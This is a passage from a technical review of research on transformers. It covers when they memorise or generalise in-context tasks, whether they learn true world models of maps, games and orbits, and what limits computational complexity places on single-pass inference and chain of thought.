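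An example with a single weight shows how the predictors differ. Suppose the training list contains only two slopes, −0.5 and 1.5, and σ² is 0.25, as in the experiments. To keep the arithmetic short, every input is 1 and the noise happens to be zero. The table gives each predictor's estimate of the slope.

| Examples seen | True slope 1.5 (on the list): memorising | True slope 1.5: generalising | True slope 0.8 (new): memorising | True slope 0.8: generalising |
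|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 1.20 | 1.33 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 1.50 | 1.41 | 1.50 | 0.75 |
| 16 | 1.50 | 1.48 | 1.50 | 0.79 |

The memorising predictor needs only one example to identify a task from its training list. On a new task, more examples only increase the probability it assigns to a wrong slope.

With up to about 64 training tasks, Raventós and colleagues' transformers behaved like the memorising predictor and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, the transformers moved towards ridge regression and did much better than the memorising predictor on new tasks, but their training loss was higher than it could have been.

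A second experiment kept the list of training tasks fixed and gave the network more sequences from each task. With up to about 16,000 tasks, the network learned the list better. Somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks the effect reversed, and extra data brought the networks closer to ridge regression, even though the data came from the same list. Raventós and colleagues call the number of tasks at which this reversal happens the task-diversity threshold. It is much higher than the 64 tasks at which the networks first depart from the memorising predictor.

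At the threshold, the memorising predictor still did clearly worse than ridge regression on new tasks, so the networks' performance there can't be explained by the training tasks covering the space well enough to stand in for the whole family. The researchers also tested whether the networks remember a long list of tasks only vaguely. They replaced each task stored in the memorising predictor with a small Gaussian cloud, and chose the width that worked best on new tasks. At moderate diversity, the networks beat this blurred predictor too.

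The threshold rose from roughly 16,000 tasks with 8 weights to 33,000 with 16 and 66,000 with 32, a modest increase given that the space of possible tasks grows exponentially with the number of weights. Weight decay, which penalises large values of the network's weights, lowered the threshold, while making a small network deeper or wider raised it.

### Whether "non-Bayesian" is the right word

Raventós and colleagues call the behaviour above the threshold non-Bayesian, which is correct in the sense they intend. An ideal Bayesian whose prior is the training distribution would keep using the list of training tasks and so get a lower training loss. The log-loss argument describes that ideal Bayesian, so it can't explain why these networks generalise.

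But ridge regression is also exact Bayesian inference, with a Gaussian prior over tasks. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues that the useful question is which assumptions make the behaviour Bayesian. A learner that starts with a preference for simple predictors could reasonably use ridge regression until it has enough evidence for the more complicated list of training tasks.

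I would be cautious about this move if the prior could be chosen freely afterwards, because many sensible predictors are optimal under some prior.

The networks' behaviour matched the particular prior that had generated the tasks, although they had seen only a sample from it. When Raventós and colleagues drew the tasks from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian, networks trained on enough tasks approached the optimal predictor for that prior instead.

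### Weighing the two predictors during training

Wurgaft and colleagues turned the preference for simplicity into a formula. They treat training as a slow Bayesian comparison of the two predictors, and the network's output as an average of both, weighted by their current posterior probabilities. After N training steps on D tasks, the log odds in favour of the memorising predictor are

η = γ N^(1−α) ΔL − log 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β)

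The first term is the evidence. ΔL is the memorising predictor's advantage in average loss on the training tasks, and the exponent 1 − α reflects that a network learns less from each further step. The second term is the penalty for complexity. K_M and K_G are the compressed sizes of the two predictors' code and stored data, and the memorising predictor's size grows as its list gets longer. The sigmoid then turns η into the memorising predictor's share of the output.

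For illustration, suppose γ is 1, α is 0.5, the advantage in loss is 0.1 and the extra penalty for the list is 40. After 10,000 steps the evidence is 100 × 0.1 = 10, so η is −30 and the network generalises. After 160,000 steps the evidence reaches 40 and the two predictors have equal weight. After a million steps η is 60 and the network memorises. If doubling the list's length doubles the penalty, the crossover moves to 640,000 steps. If the longer list also halves the advantage in loss, because the two predictors now agree more often, the crossover moves to 2.56 million steps.

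The formula therefore predicts that networks trained on few tasks memorise them early, and that the time to memorisation grows faster than the number of tasks. It also predicts transient generalisation, in which a network handles new tasks well at first but loses this ability as training continues. Wurgaft and colleagues credit Singh and colleagues with popularising this effect in 2023.

The researchers tested the formula on transformers in three settings. The first was linear regression, and the second used urns with different mixtures of balls, which work like coins with more than two sides. The third was a classification task in which the network saw labelled items followed by a noisy copy of one of them, and could either recall the item's label from training or copy it from the context. The researchers fitted α, β and γ to some combinations of training time and diversity, then predicted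 the rest. Over 72 sets of conditions, each with 11 training runs, the average fit to the networks' predictions was R² = 0.97 for regression, 92% agreement for classification and a rank correlation of 0.97 for the urns. The time to memorisation also grew faster than the number of tasks, as predicted.

That is a very good fit for three free parameters, but it covers only the networks' outputs on sequences from the training tasks. The researchers also supplied the two predictors. In three of the classification conditions, their complexity measure didn't capture how readily networks memorise a short list, so they multiplied the generalising predictor's code size by five. Networks trained at a constant learning rate also tended to level off before fully memorising, which the formula doesn't predict. Reducing the learning rate during training sometimes removed this discrepancy, but small changes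 to the schedule could bring it back.

### Whether generalisation always fades

Raventós and colleagues trained small networks for up to two million steps. Above the threshold, the distance to ridge regression kept shrinking, so they concluded that these networks learn differently and are not just undertrained. Wurgaft and colleagues present their own regression runs as a refutation. With 256 and 512 tasks, their networks moved closer to both ridge regression and the memorising predictor, but faster towards the memorising one. This shows that long training can favour memorisation even while a network still generalises. It doesn't contradict Raventós and colleagues' measurement, because the distance to ridge regression shrank in these runs too. The claim that generalisation would eventually fade is extrapolated from the trend.

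In a preprint, Cagnetta and Christensen calculate when the change should come in the urn setting, with no fitted parameters. The generalising predictor is the add-one rule from the coins, extended to more symbols. The rule is the same for every urn, so the amount of data needed to learn it doesn't depend on the number of urns. Learning the list takes more data when there are more urns, because D urns with K kinds of ball have D(K − 1) free probabilities. After n training symbols, even an ideal learner has an average excess loss of about D(K − 1)/(2n) compared with one that knows the list. With 512 urns and 32 kinds of ball, there are 15,872 free probabilities, and training on 100 symbols per probability leaves an excess of 0.005 in natural logarithms.

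One-layer transformers matched both predictions. Their loss on new urns fell at a point that didn't depend on D, then rose steeply once the training symbols outnumbered the probabilities in the list. Cagnetta and Christensen conclude that generalisation must fade as the data grow, unless something constrains the learner, such as a limit on parameters or training time.

Limited storage may be such a constraint. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) studies two-layer transformers trained on finite sets of Markov chains, in which each symbol depends only on the one before. Cutting connections one at a time revealed separate circuits for generalising and memorising. The generalising circuit uses attention to find earlier occurrences of the current symbol and what followed them. The memorising circuit combines the whole context into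 a representation of which chain produced it, which later layers use to retrieve the stored probabilities.

Gibson and colleagues found two thresholds. Below the lower one, the memorising circuit becomes dominant before the better generalising circuit has formed. Between the thresholds, the network generalises first and memorises later, and the delay grows closer to the upper threshold, roughly as the inverse square of the distance to it. They hypothesise that beyond the upper threshold the network can't store and retrieve the chains reliably, so it generalises indefinitely. This is compatible with Cagnetta and Christensen's conclusion, which applies to learners with enough capacity to store the list.

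### How many tasks are enough

Competing circuits may not be needed to explain the effect. In the preprint *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, Turnbull and Simon (2026) studied learners that only fit a weighted sum of fixed functions of the input. On the regression task, these learners also generalise and then memorise.

Turnbull and Simon explain this by splitting the memorising predictor into polynomial terms, which such learners acquire in order from simple to complicated. A learner starts by predicting with the average training task. It then learns a term that sums the products of each example's input and output, which approximates ridge regression when there are many examples. This term depends only on the mean and covariance of the training tasks. Higher-degree terms depend on finer details of the particular training tasks, and learning them turns the predictor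 into the memorising one. On this account, a network that generalises has underfitted the memorising predictor.

If so, the number of tasks matters only because a larger random sample has statistics closer to those of the Gaussian family. Turnbull and Simon tested this with four tasks in three dimensions, chosen to have zero mean and the same variance in every direction. A learner with fixed random features predicted almost perfectly on new tasks, and had not memorised the four training tasks after a billion samples.

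They also trained 12-layer transformers on sets of 256 eight-dimensional tasks, with means and covariances matched across the sets. With ordinary random tasks, the network approached ridge regression and then memorised. When they reduced the fourth cumulant, a measure of how far the tasks' distribution departs from a Gaussian in its peak and tails, to 30% of its original value, memorisation came later. When they removed it, the network kept generalising throughout training. The two altered sets were also symmetric, unlike the ordinary one, so the comparison between them is cleaner. Wurgaft and colleagues' formula does not easily explain this difference, because the sets were the same size and the memorising predictors performed similarly.

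Raventós and colleagues' networks also learned the right predictor for Laplace tasks, so how Gaussian the training tasks are can't be the general criterion. More generally, the training tasks might need to match the family in whatever statistics the network learns early. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) also defines diversity by something other than the number of tasks, namely the low-dimensional subspaces they occupy. It reports generalisation to regions with zero probability in training, including in experiments with GPT-2-type transformers.

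Dataset size is therefore a poor predictor of whether a network will infer new tasks. Below the threshold, more sequences from the same tasks made Raventós and colleagues' networks worse at new ones. Prior-data fitted networks largely avoid this problem because their designers can generate a new task for every training table. A language model's training text is a fixed collection. Raventós and colleagues point out that it's unclear how to divide such a collection into tasks or measure their diversity, so a threshold measured in regression problems can't be applied directly to text.

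Some evidence comes from data closer to language. In experiments by Qin and colleagues, a language model learned either a collection of heuristics or the underlying grammar, depending on how diverse and complex its training sentences were. Wurgaft and colleagues suggest that the same trade-off between loss and complexity could explain this result, but they haven't tested it.

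## Accurate predictions from a wrong model of the world

A network that has learned a grammar and one that has learned a set of heuristics can make the same predictions for most sentences. It is easier to tell a correct model from heuristics in domains such as street maps and board games, where researchers know every hidden state and every legal move. A network has a world model of such a domain if its internal states match the domain's states and change correctly with each move. Some networks predict the next move almost perfectly but still fail tests for a world model.

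### A street with four junctions

Suppose a street runs from west to east through four junctions, A, B, C and D. A driver starts at A and moves one junction east (E) or west (W) at each step. The driver can only go east at A and only west at D, but can go either way at B and C. A network trains on records of drives, such as EEWE, and learns to predict the next letter.

The usual test is whether the network's top prediction is a legal move. After the first move, a predictor could always pass this test by predicting a U-turn, without any information about the driver's position. It would do badly on log loss, because a driver who turns at random goes back only half the time at B and C. But rare mistakes barely affect log loss. On a street with 1,000 junctions, a random driver spends about one step in a thousand at the ends, and a predictor that always gave E and W equal odds would be wrong only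 there.

B and C allow the same next moves, so a test of the next move alone can't tell them apart. The difference appears one step later, because a driver can go east twice from B but only once from C. The Myhill-Nerode theorem, a 1950s result about formal languages, uses such differences to define a state. Two histories lead to the same state if the same continuations are legal after both.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) turned this definition into two tests in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They counted a move as allowed if the network gave it a probability above 1%.

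| Test | Example histories | Junctions reached | What a correct model allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression | E and EEW | B and B | The same routes after both |
| Distinction | E and EE | B and C | EE after the first history only |

A network that treated every history as a separate place could pass the distinction test but would fail the compression test. Vafa and colleagues proved that a network that predicted exactly the legal moves after every possible history would pass both. The tests are useful because real networks occasionally predict the wrong moves.

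### Taxi routes and seating puzzles

They first applied the tests to Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They converted taxi trips into sequences that list the origin, the destination and then a compass direction for each turn. They trained one transformer on shortest routes, another on shortest routes under varying traffic and a third on random walks through the streets. The first transformer found a shortest route for 97% of new pairs of origin and destination.

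| Training routes | Top prediction legal | Intersection found by linear probe | Compression | Distinction (precision) | Distinction (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, varying traffic | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Precision is the share of differences in the network's answers that are real, and recall is the share of real differences that appear in its answers. A perfect model would score 1 on all three tests.

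The low scores had practical consequences. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 10% of the turns with random legal ones to simulate detours, the share of valid routes from the shortest-route network fell from 99% to 8%. The random-walk network was unaffected by this change, and still produced valid routes 74% of the time when they replaced three quarters of the turns.

A map reconstructed from the random-walk network's routes included streets running in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. Correct routes with random errors added at the network's error rate gave a map much closer to the real one, so the network's mistakes were not just random errors.

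The compression and distinction tests used histories from random walks. A network trained only on shortest routes would rarely have seen similar ones, and the log-loss argument doesn't apply to inputs that don't occur in training. The random-walk network's score of 0.50 is therefore the more informative failure. It scored 1 when the test compared only the next move, so its errors appeared in longer continuations. The test is strict, though, because a pair of histories fails if just one of 30 sampled continuations is allowed after the first but not the second.

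Vafa and colleagues also gave language models seating puzzles with three people and three chairs. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it usually accepted a further clue after one set and rejected it after the other, which gave it a compression score of 0.21. The best of the eight models scored 0.53. All eight date from 2024 or earlier, so these figures are weak evidence about current models.

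### The Othello dispute

Experiments with the board game Othello have produced evidence both for and against the idea that networks learn a model of the game. In 2023, Li and colleagues trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on lists of moves, without showing it a board or the rules. Probes could recover the board from its activations, and when the researchers edited this internal board, the predicted moves became legal for the edited version. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that these probes might have computed the board themselves, because they were nonlinear. Nanda and colleagues then found that linear probes and edits also worked if they labelled each disc "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out that recall of familiar games can't explain the results either, because performance stayed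 high with large parts of the game tree missing from training. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) report up to 99% accuracy in recovering the board layout from seven language models without supervision. However, a 2024 analysis on the forum LessWrong concluded that Othello-GPT relies on a "bag of heuristics". The tests by Vafa and colleagues suggest that whether a network learns an accurate model depends on the training games. Two networks did well on the older tests, but the one trained on randomly generated games scored 0.98 for compression and at least 0.99 for distinction, while the one trained on championship games scored 0.00 for compression.

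### The inductive bias probe

All these tests examine a network on the task it trained for. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked instead what a network carries over to a new task in the same world. How the network generalises from a few examples of that task shows its inductive bias. On the street with four junctions, their procedure would work like this:

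1. Choose a world model to test. Here the state is the driver's junction.
2. Invent a task that depends only on the state, by flipping a coin for each junction. Say A and C get the label 1, and B and D get 0.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the trained network on a few histories with these labels. Vafa and colleagues used 100 examples.
4. Record the labels it gives to other histories.
5. Return to the original network, flip the coins again and repeat, 100 times in all.

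A network with a bias towards junctions would always give EEW and EWE the same label, because both lead to B. It would give EEW and EE the same label in only about half the runs, because EE leads to C, which gets a separate coin flip. The first property is called respecting state and the second is called distinguishing state. Each is scored so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

On a street with five positions, a transformer whose top prediction was always legal scored only 0.48 for respecting state and 0.68 for distinguishing it. On Othello, the scores were 0.70 and 0.62. The networks also tended to give the same labels to different boards that allowed the same next moves, much as a network might merge B and C. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned networks to output the board, some of the predicted boards had discs in the wrong places but allowed exactly the same legal moves as the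 true board.

Despite these low scores, the networks may still have learned something useful about the board. In a separate test, the transformer had to identify which colour had more discs. It reached 96% accuracy if it had first trained on Othello moves, and 75% if it had not.

### Orbits without gravity

The best-known use of the probe concerns planetary orbits. Johannes Kepler described the orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict a planet's position. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between two bodies that is proportional to the product of their masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. Newton's law also applies to problems that Kepler's description doesn't cover.

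Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own token, so the network could predict positions the way a language model predicts words. Its predictions for new systems had an R² above 0.9999. For predictions one step ahead, its mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a baseline that repeats the planet's last position.

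They then fine-tuned the network to output the force on each planet in our solar system, giving it the correct force at 1% of the positions. It predicted the other forces badly. In a larger test, they fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of systems and ran symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits the predictions. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples. In one formula, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*)), where *m* is a mass, and didn't depend on distance. A simple predictor that received the true masses, positions and velocities did well on the same task, and the search recovered Newton's law from its predictions in all five samples.

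That comparison favours the simple predictor, because a planet's own mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier star. The force depends on the planet's mass, which can't be inferred from positions alone. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem in the first test by rescaling the forces within each orbit, and in the second by including two labelled points from every test orbit. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where the mass ratio can be inferred from the motions. The formula was still wrong, with a force that fell exponentially with distance.

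The five formulas are good evidence that the network's force predictions followed no simple law. They don't establish that the network contained five separate laws, because symbolic regression returns a formula for any set of predictions, however disorderly.

Vafa and colleagues ran a smaller test on o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three language models from 2025. They gave each model the strength of the force at 10 of 450 positions, without saying what the numbers were, and asked it to fill in the rest. Most of the models' answers were poor, even though their training text would have included Newton's law.

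### How a transformer came to compute forces

In a February 2026 reply, *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues traced the failure to three choices in the set-up. The first was the encoding. Because each of the 7,000 bins starts with a random vector, the network has to learn from data that neighbouring bins are close together in space. In the trained network, a linear probe recovered the coordinates from these vectors with an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. A network can't calculate gravity well without accurate distances. Using fewer bins helped, but Liu and colleagues preferred to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers.

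Using ordinary coordinates required training with squared error instead of log loss over bins. Vafa and colleagues had found that squared error worked less well. Liu and colleagues found that small errors built up as the network predicted from its own earlier predictions, until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. They solved this by adding random noise to the earlier positions during training, so that the network learned to predict from imperfect inputs. With the right amount of noise, ordinary coordinates worked better than bins at every training set size they tried.

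These two changes improved the predictions, but the network still encoded ellipses more accurately than forces. The third change was to let it see only the two latest positions. If **r** is the position of the planet relative to the sun, Δt the time between observations and GM the strength of the sun's gravity, Newton's law gives approximately

**r**(t + Δt) ≈ 2**r**(t) − **r**(t − Δt) − Δt² GM **r**(t)/|**r**(t)|³

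The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last is the pull of the sun. For example, on a circular orbit of radius 1, with GM = 1 and Δt = 0.2, the last two positions might be (0.980, −0.199) and (1, 0). Moving in a straight line would take the planet to (1.020, 0.199). The pull subtracts 0.04 from the first coordinate, which gives (0.980, 0.199), the correct position to three decimal places.

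This calculation needs two positions, because one contains no information about velocity. With a longer history, a model could instead fit an ellipse to all the earlier points and continue along it. Liu and colleagues used linear probes to look for the quantities each method needs.

| Positions the network can see | Probe fit for forces (R²) | Probe fit for the ellipse's parameters (R²) |
|---|---|---|
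| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Intermediate lengths gave a gradual transition between the two. The networks with longer histories also predicted more accurately, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise.

So a general architecture can learn to compute forces from positions alone, but Liu and colleagues helped it by choosing a context of two positions, because they knew the form of Newton's equation. They also kept the sun's mass the same in every orbit. If it varied, as it did in Vafa and colleagues' data, two positions would not be enough to determine the force, and the network would need at least one more. The evidence comes only from probes. Liu and colleagues did not edit the encoded force to see whether the predicted position changed accordingly, or repeat the test in which a network has to output forces after a little fine-tuning.

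### Forcing an illegal move

Chess networks can be tested without probes or a threshold for what counts as allowed. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) required only that a network never make an illegal move. This is a weaker requirement than Vafa and colleagues' tests because the network didn't have to consider every legal move.

Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 transformers on six collections of chess games, some random and some played by people or chess programs, using four training objectives. Networks trained on the largest collections made legal moves between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time on ordinary test games. They then had each network play black against adversaries that made only legal moves. The strongest adversary used the network's own probabilities to choose each move so that an illegal reply was as likely as possible.

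None of the networks passed. One trained on 10 million random games eventually made an illegal move in 97% of games against this adversary. A network trained on 16 million games between people failed in just under 40% of games that began with openings from its training data, but in 86% of those that began with 60 random legal moves. Balogh and Jelasity think it did better from the familiar openings because it favoured good moves, which kept the game close to positions it knew. Many networks also suddenly became unreliable once a game passed 150 moves, the length of the longest games in their training data, although the rules of chess are the same at any length.

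More training data made every kind of network harder to defeat. Training a network to report both the board and the next move made almost no difference.

Even when the networks failed, a probe could often read the board from them. Another adversary tried to mislead this probe, and some of its games also ended in illegal moves. For networks trained on large collections, 81% to 98% of those moves were also illegal on the board that the probe recovered. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the predictions had little causal connection to the encoded board. But they read the board from the final layer, and a network might use it in earlier layers, where the Othello researchers made their edits.

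### A failed model or a sufficient one

These results may mean that training failed to find the true model, or that it found a different model that was good enough for the predictions it had to make. The orbits fit the second explanation well. An ellipse correctly describes a single planet's path around a fixed sun, and Liu and colleagues' network predicted best when it encoded one, since nothing in its training required it to represent a force. A similar explanation works for the championship Othello games. Strong players avoid bad moves as well as illegal ones, so a network that sees only their games has little evidence about which of the unplayed moves are legal.

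This explanation works less well for the random-walk taxi network and the chess network trained on random games. Their training data covered a wide range of legal moves, and the true rules would have predicted that data at least as well as whatever the networks learned. The networks' mistakes are failures at the task they were trained for, but they occur in situations too rare to raise the average loss much. Since larger collections of games made the chess networks more reliable, some of these failures may come from too little training.

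A third possibility is that training a transformer only to predict the next token does too little to make it form the right states. Unlike a recurrent network, a transformer can look up earlier moves. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds a second objective, which is to predict the network's next internal state from its current one and the next token. The paper proves that if a network meets both objectives perfectly, each internal state contains everything from the past that matters for the future. On the street with four junctions, a state that recorded only "both turns are legal" would no longer be enough, because another E could lead either to C, where both turns are still legal, or to D, where only W is.

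In their experiments, this training produced more compact representations and better planning than next-token prediction alone. However, the theorem doesn't require the network to merge E and EEW, since a state that kept the full history would also satisfy it. Any pressure to merge them has to come from something else, such as the limited size of the internal state.

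## What one pass through a network cannot compute, and what written-out steps add

More data or a different training objective might have corrected many of the world models in the previous section, but some limits remain however much data there is. Calculating the correct posterior can take more computation than any practical method provides, and a single pass through a transformer allows only a fixed number of successive steps, no matter how long the input is.

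### Inference as hard as any puzzle

Suppose a host can invite Ann, Ben and Cat. At least one of Ann and Ben has to come, Ann won't come without Cat, and Ben and Cat can't both come. A Bayesian network can represent this problem. Each guest has a node that is yes or no with equal probability. Each rule has a node that is true if the guest list satisfies the rule, and a final node is true if all the rule nodes are true. Two of the eight possible lists work (Ben alone, or Ann with Cat), so the final node is true with probability 0.25.

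With 300 guests and a thousand rules, the network is still fairly small, because extra nodes can combine the rules two at a time and no node needs a large table. But there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible lists, and to find out whether the final node's probability is above zero, the host has to know whether any of them satisfies every rule. This is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-hard. A fast method for solving every instance would give fast methods for a huge family of other problems, and most computer scientists think no such method exists. Cooper used this kind of encoding in 1990 to prove that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard (explained in Huggins, 2013, *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*).

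Dagum and Luby proved in 1993 that approximation with a guaranteed accuracy is NP-hard too. If a fast method could estimate any posterior even to within 0.4, the party's host could use it to solve the puzzle. The host assumes that all the rules hold and asks how probable it is that Ann comes. If the estimate is at least 0.5, the true probability is at least 0.1, so some workable list includes her. If the estimate is lower, the true probability is below 0.9, so some workable list leaves her out. The host fixes Ann's answer accordingly, asks about Ben, and has a complete list after 300 questions. If that list breaks a rule, no workable list existed.

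These proofs are about methods that must work on every network, so they don't show that a typical problem is hard. The party network has two features that many real networks lack. One is its strict rules. Dagum and Luby (1997), in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian Inference*, note that the hardness result applies to networks with conditional probabilities arbitrarily close to 0. They found a fast sampling algorithm for networks where each variable's probabilities change only moderately with the values of its parents. In the garden example, the street is wet with probability 0.9 after rain and 0.1 otherwise, a ratio of 9. For the host's rules, the probabilities are 1 and 0, so the ratio is infinite.

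The other feature is that the rules connect the guests in a tangle. Treewidth measures roughly how many variables a method has to consider together, and it is small for graphs that are close to trees. If it stays below a fixed bound, exact inference takes time proportional to the size of the network, according to Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag in *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks*. The copied manuscripts and hidden Markov models both have low treewidth, which is why belief propagation was fast on the manuscripts. Kwisthout and colleagues also prove that an algorithm that accepts arbitrary networks can be efficient only where treewidth is small. Their proof assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjectured lower limit on the time any method needs to solve satisfiability problems.

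### Paying for inference in advance

Amortised inference can make each answer fast to compute, but the network must first be trained. Jia, Zhou and Li (2018), in *Using Deep Neural Network Approximate Bayesian Network*, trained an ordinary neural network to estimate posteriors for Alarm, a diagnostic Bayesian network with 37 variables. An exact algorithm first calculated the posteriors for 10,000 random sets of observations, and the neural network learned from half of them. In a test on 320 of the others, 99.97% of its probabilities were within 0.1 of the exact ones. It took about a thousandth of a second per query, while a standard sampling method took 3.4 seconds and was less accurate. On a Bayesian network with only eight variables, however, sampling was more accurate.

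Jia and colleagues acknowledge that they moved the difficulty of inference into training. They didn't try larger Bayesian networks because computing a single exact answer could take minutes or hours, and they needed thousands.

Prior-data fitted networks avoid this problem by learning from samples, but samples can leave out the case that matters. In data drawn from the 300-guest network, a list that satisfies all thousand rules would almost never appear. A neural network could reach a nearly perfect loss by always predicting that some rule is broken, without learning anything about which guests to invite. Even unlimited training is unlikely to solve this in general. If neural networks of moderate size could answer every such question, they would solve satisfiability quickly, and theorists doubt that such networks exist.

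### A fixed number of parallel steps

Inference in a hidden Markov model is easy by this standard, because it takes only one small update per symbol. It is harder for a transformer because each update builds on the last, and the transformer has a fixed number of layers. A longer input adds computation within each layer but doesn't add layers.

Theorists study this limit with Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve if the number of gates grows no faster than a polynomial in the input length. Besides AND, OR and NOT, these circuits can use threshold gates, which output 1 if at least a set number of their inputs are 1. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2023 that transformers with a fixed number of layers and realistic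 numerical precision can solve only problems in TC⁰.

Tracking a ball under shuffled cups is the standard example of what this seems to exclude. If the ball starts under the first of five cups and a performer swaps the cups in positions 1 and 3, then 3 and 5, then 2 and 4, the ball moves to position 3, then to 5, and stays there. One person following the ball through 1,000 swaps needs 1,000 steps. A team could merge neighbouring swaps into single rearrangements, then merge those in pairs, and so on, and finish in ten rounds, but the number of rounds still grows with the number of swaps. A table of all the answers for 1,000 swaps would take one step to use, but it would need 10¹⁰⁰⁰ entries because there are ten possible swaps each time.

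Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) explain in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* that following five shuffled objects is among the hardest problems in NC¹, the class of problems solvable by small circuits whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length. A method that could track the cups in a fixed number of rounds, however long the shuffle, would therefore give a fixed-depth solution to every problem in NC¹, making TC⁰ and NC¹ equal. Most theorists conjecture that the two classes differ. Nobody has proved this, or even that any problem solvable in polynomial time lies outside TC⁰, so the limit on transformers depends on the conjecture.

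A circuit of fixed depth can still do some kinds of tracking. To find out whether a light is on, it only has to count how often someone flipped the switch, because the order doesn't matter. *A First-Principles Theory of Slow Thinking and Active Perception* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that TC⁰ also includes multiplying integers and adding long lists of numbers. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) therefore overstates the limits by listing multi-digit addition among the things that fixed-depth transformers can't compute. Circuit depth doesn't explain the mistakes that real transformers often make in addition.

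Merrill and colleagues prove that Mamba has the same limit as the transformer, even though it processes symbols in order. In their experiments, neither architecture with a fixed number of layers learned to combine long series of rearrangements, while a simple recurrent network needed only one layer. These results complicate the ranking by Agarwal and colleagues, in which Mamba could carry a belief forward and the LSTM couldn't. That ranking came from short sequences and one training procedure, whereas the proof is about what happens as sequences grow.

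For the same reason, the result can't explain the illegal chess moves described in the previous section. Merrill and colleagues show that tracking a chessboard is as hard as tracking the cups if each move is given only by its start and end squares. But a large enough transformer could track games of any fixed length, and the networks made illegal moves in games of ordinary length.

### Which hidden Markov models a transformer can follow

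In the two-state process used to introduce belief states, a symbol's influence was multiplied by 0.8 with each step back. Only about 1% of it remains after 20 steps, so a transformer can ignore everything older and still predict well. But with the cups, the first swap matters as much as the last.

Hu, Liu and Jin (2024) also found this difference in *On Limitation of Transformer for Learning HMMs*. They trained transformers and recurrent networks on five million sequences of 120 symbols from each of several processes. Some processes had random probabilities, and the influence of their past faded quickly. In the structured ones, each symbol had its own cycle and moved the hidden state one place around it. The hardest version revealed the hidden state only occasionally, and the network had to predict it at those moments.

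| Process | Number of layers the transformers needed |
|---|---|
| Random probabilities | The same for any length |
| Cycles, with exact beliefs as training targets | Roughly proportional to the logarithm of the length |
| Cycles, with the state rarely revealed | No depth they tried worked well |

Hu and colleagues also proved that a transformer with L layers can represent the solution for any hidden Markov model on sequences of up to 2ᴸ symbols. Seven layers are therefore enough for their 120-symbol sequences, so depth alone doesn't explain the failures in the last row. Hu and colleagues suggest that the training signal was too sparse, because most symbols in this process don't show whether the network has the state right.

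The transformers learned to track beliefs in every process when the training data included the exact beliefs. They had trouble only when they had to discover the beliefs by predicting symbols. Recurrent networks learned all the tasks, and did so faster. Because the transformers' success depended on the training target, it is more important to know which target Agarwal and colleagues used in their wind tunnel, which their description left ambiguous.

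These 2024 experiments used small networks, so larger transformers might do better on the hard cases. In a July 2026 preprint, Yang and colleagues prove a limit for transformers of any fixed size, assuming TC⁰ is strictly smaller than NC¹. They encode a cups-and-ball game in a hidden Markov model and show that no such transformer matches the hidden Markov model's predictions on sequences of every length. For each choice of layers, attention heads, width and precision, the error stays above some positive number.

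The theorem rules out a finite transformer that performs exact inference for this process on inputs of all lengths in a single pass, but it gives little information about the size of the error. Yang and colleagues measure the error by adding up the divergence at each position, with each position given half the weight of the one before. On this measure, a network that made its first mistake at the hundredth symbol would have an error below 10⁻²⁹. A bigger network could also make its first mistake later, so the error can shrink as the network grows, though it stays above zero.

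### What written-out steps add

A language model can use more than one pass by writing out its reasoning as a chain of thought. It reads each symbol it has written as new input, so a result from the last layer becomes available to the first layer of the next pass. With the cups, the model can write the ball's position after every swap. Each pass then only has to combine the last written position with the next swap, which takes a table of 50 entries. The number of successive steps now grows with the length of the text, even though the number of layers stays the same.

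How much written-out steps help depends on how much the model writes. *Compositional Reasoning with Transformers, RNNs, and Chain of Thought* (Yehudai, Amsel and Bruna, 2025) studies questions that break down into a tree of smaller ones, such as which US state's highest mountain is the lowest. It proves that a transformer of fixed depth can answer every such question with n parts by writing about n symbols, but that about log n symbols are not enough if the complexity classes TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. The table combines this account with those of Yang and Yuan and colleagues, who review earlier theorems.

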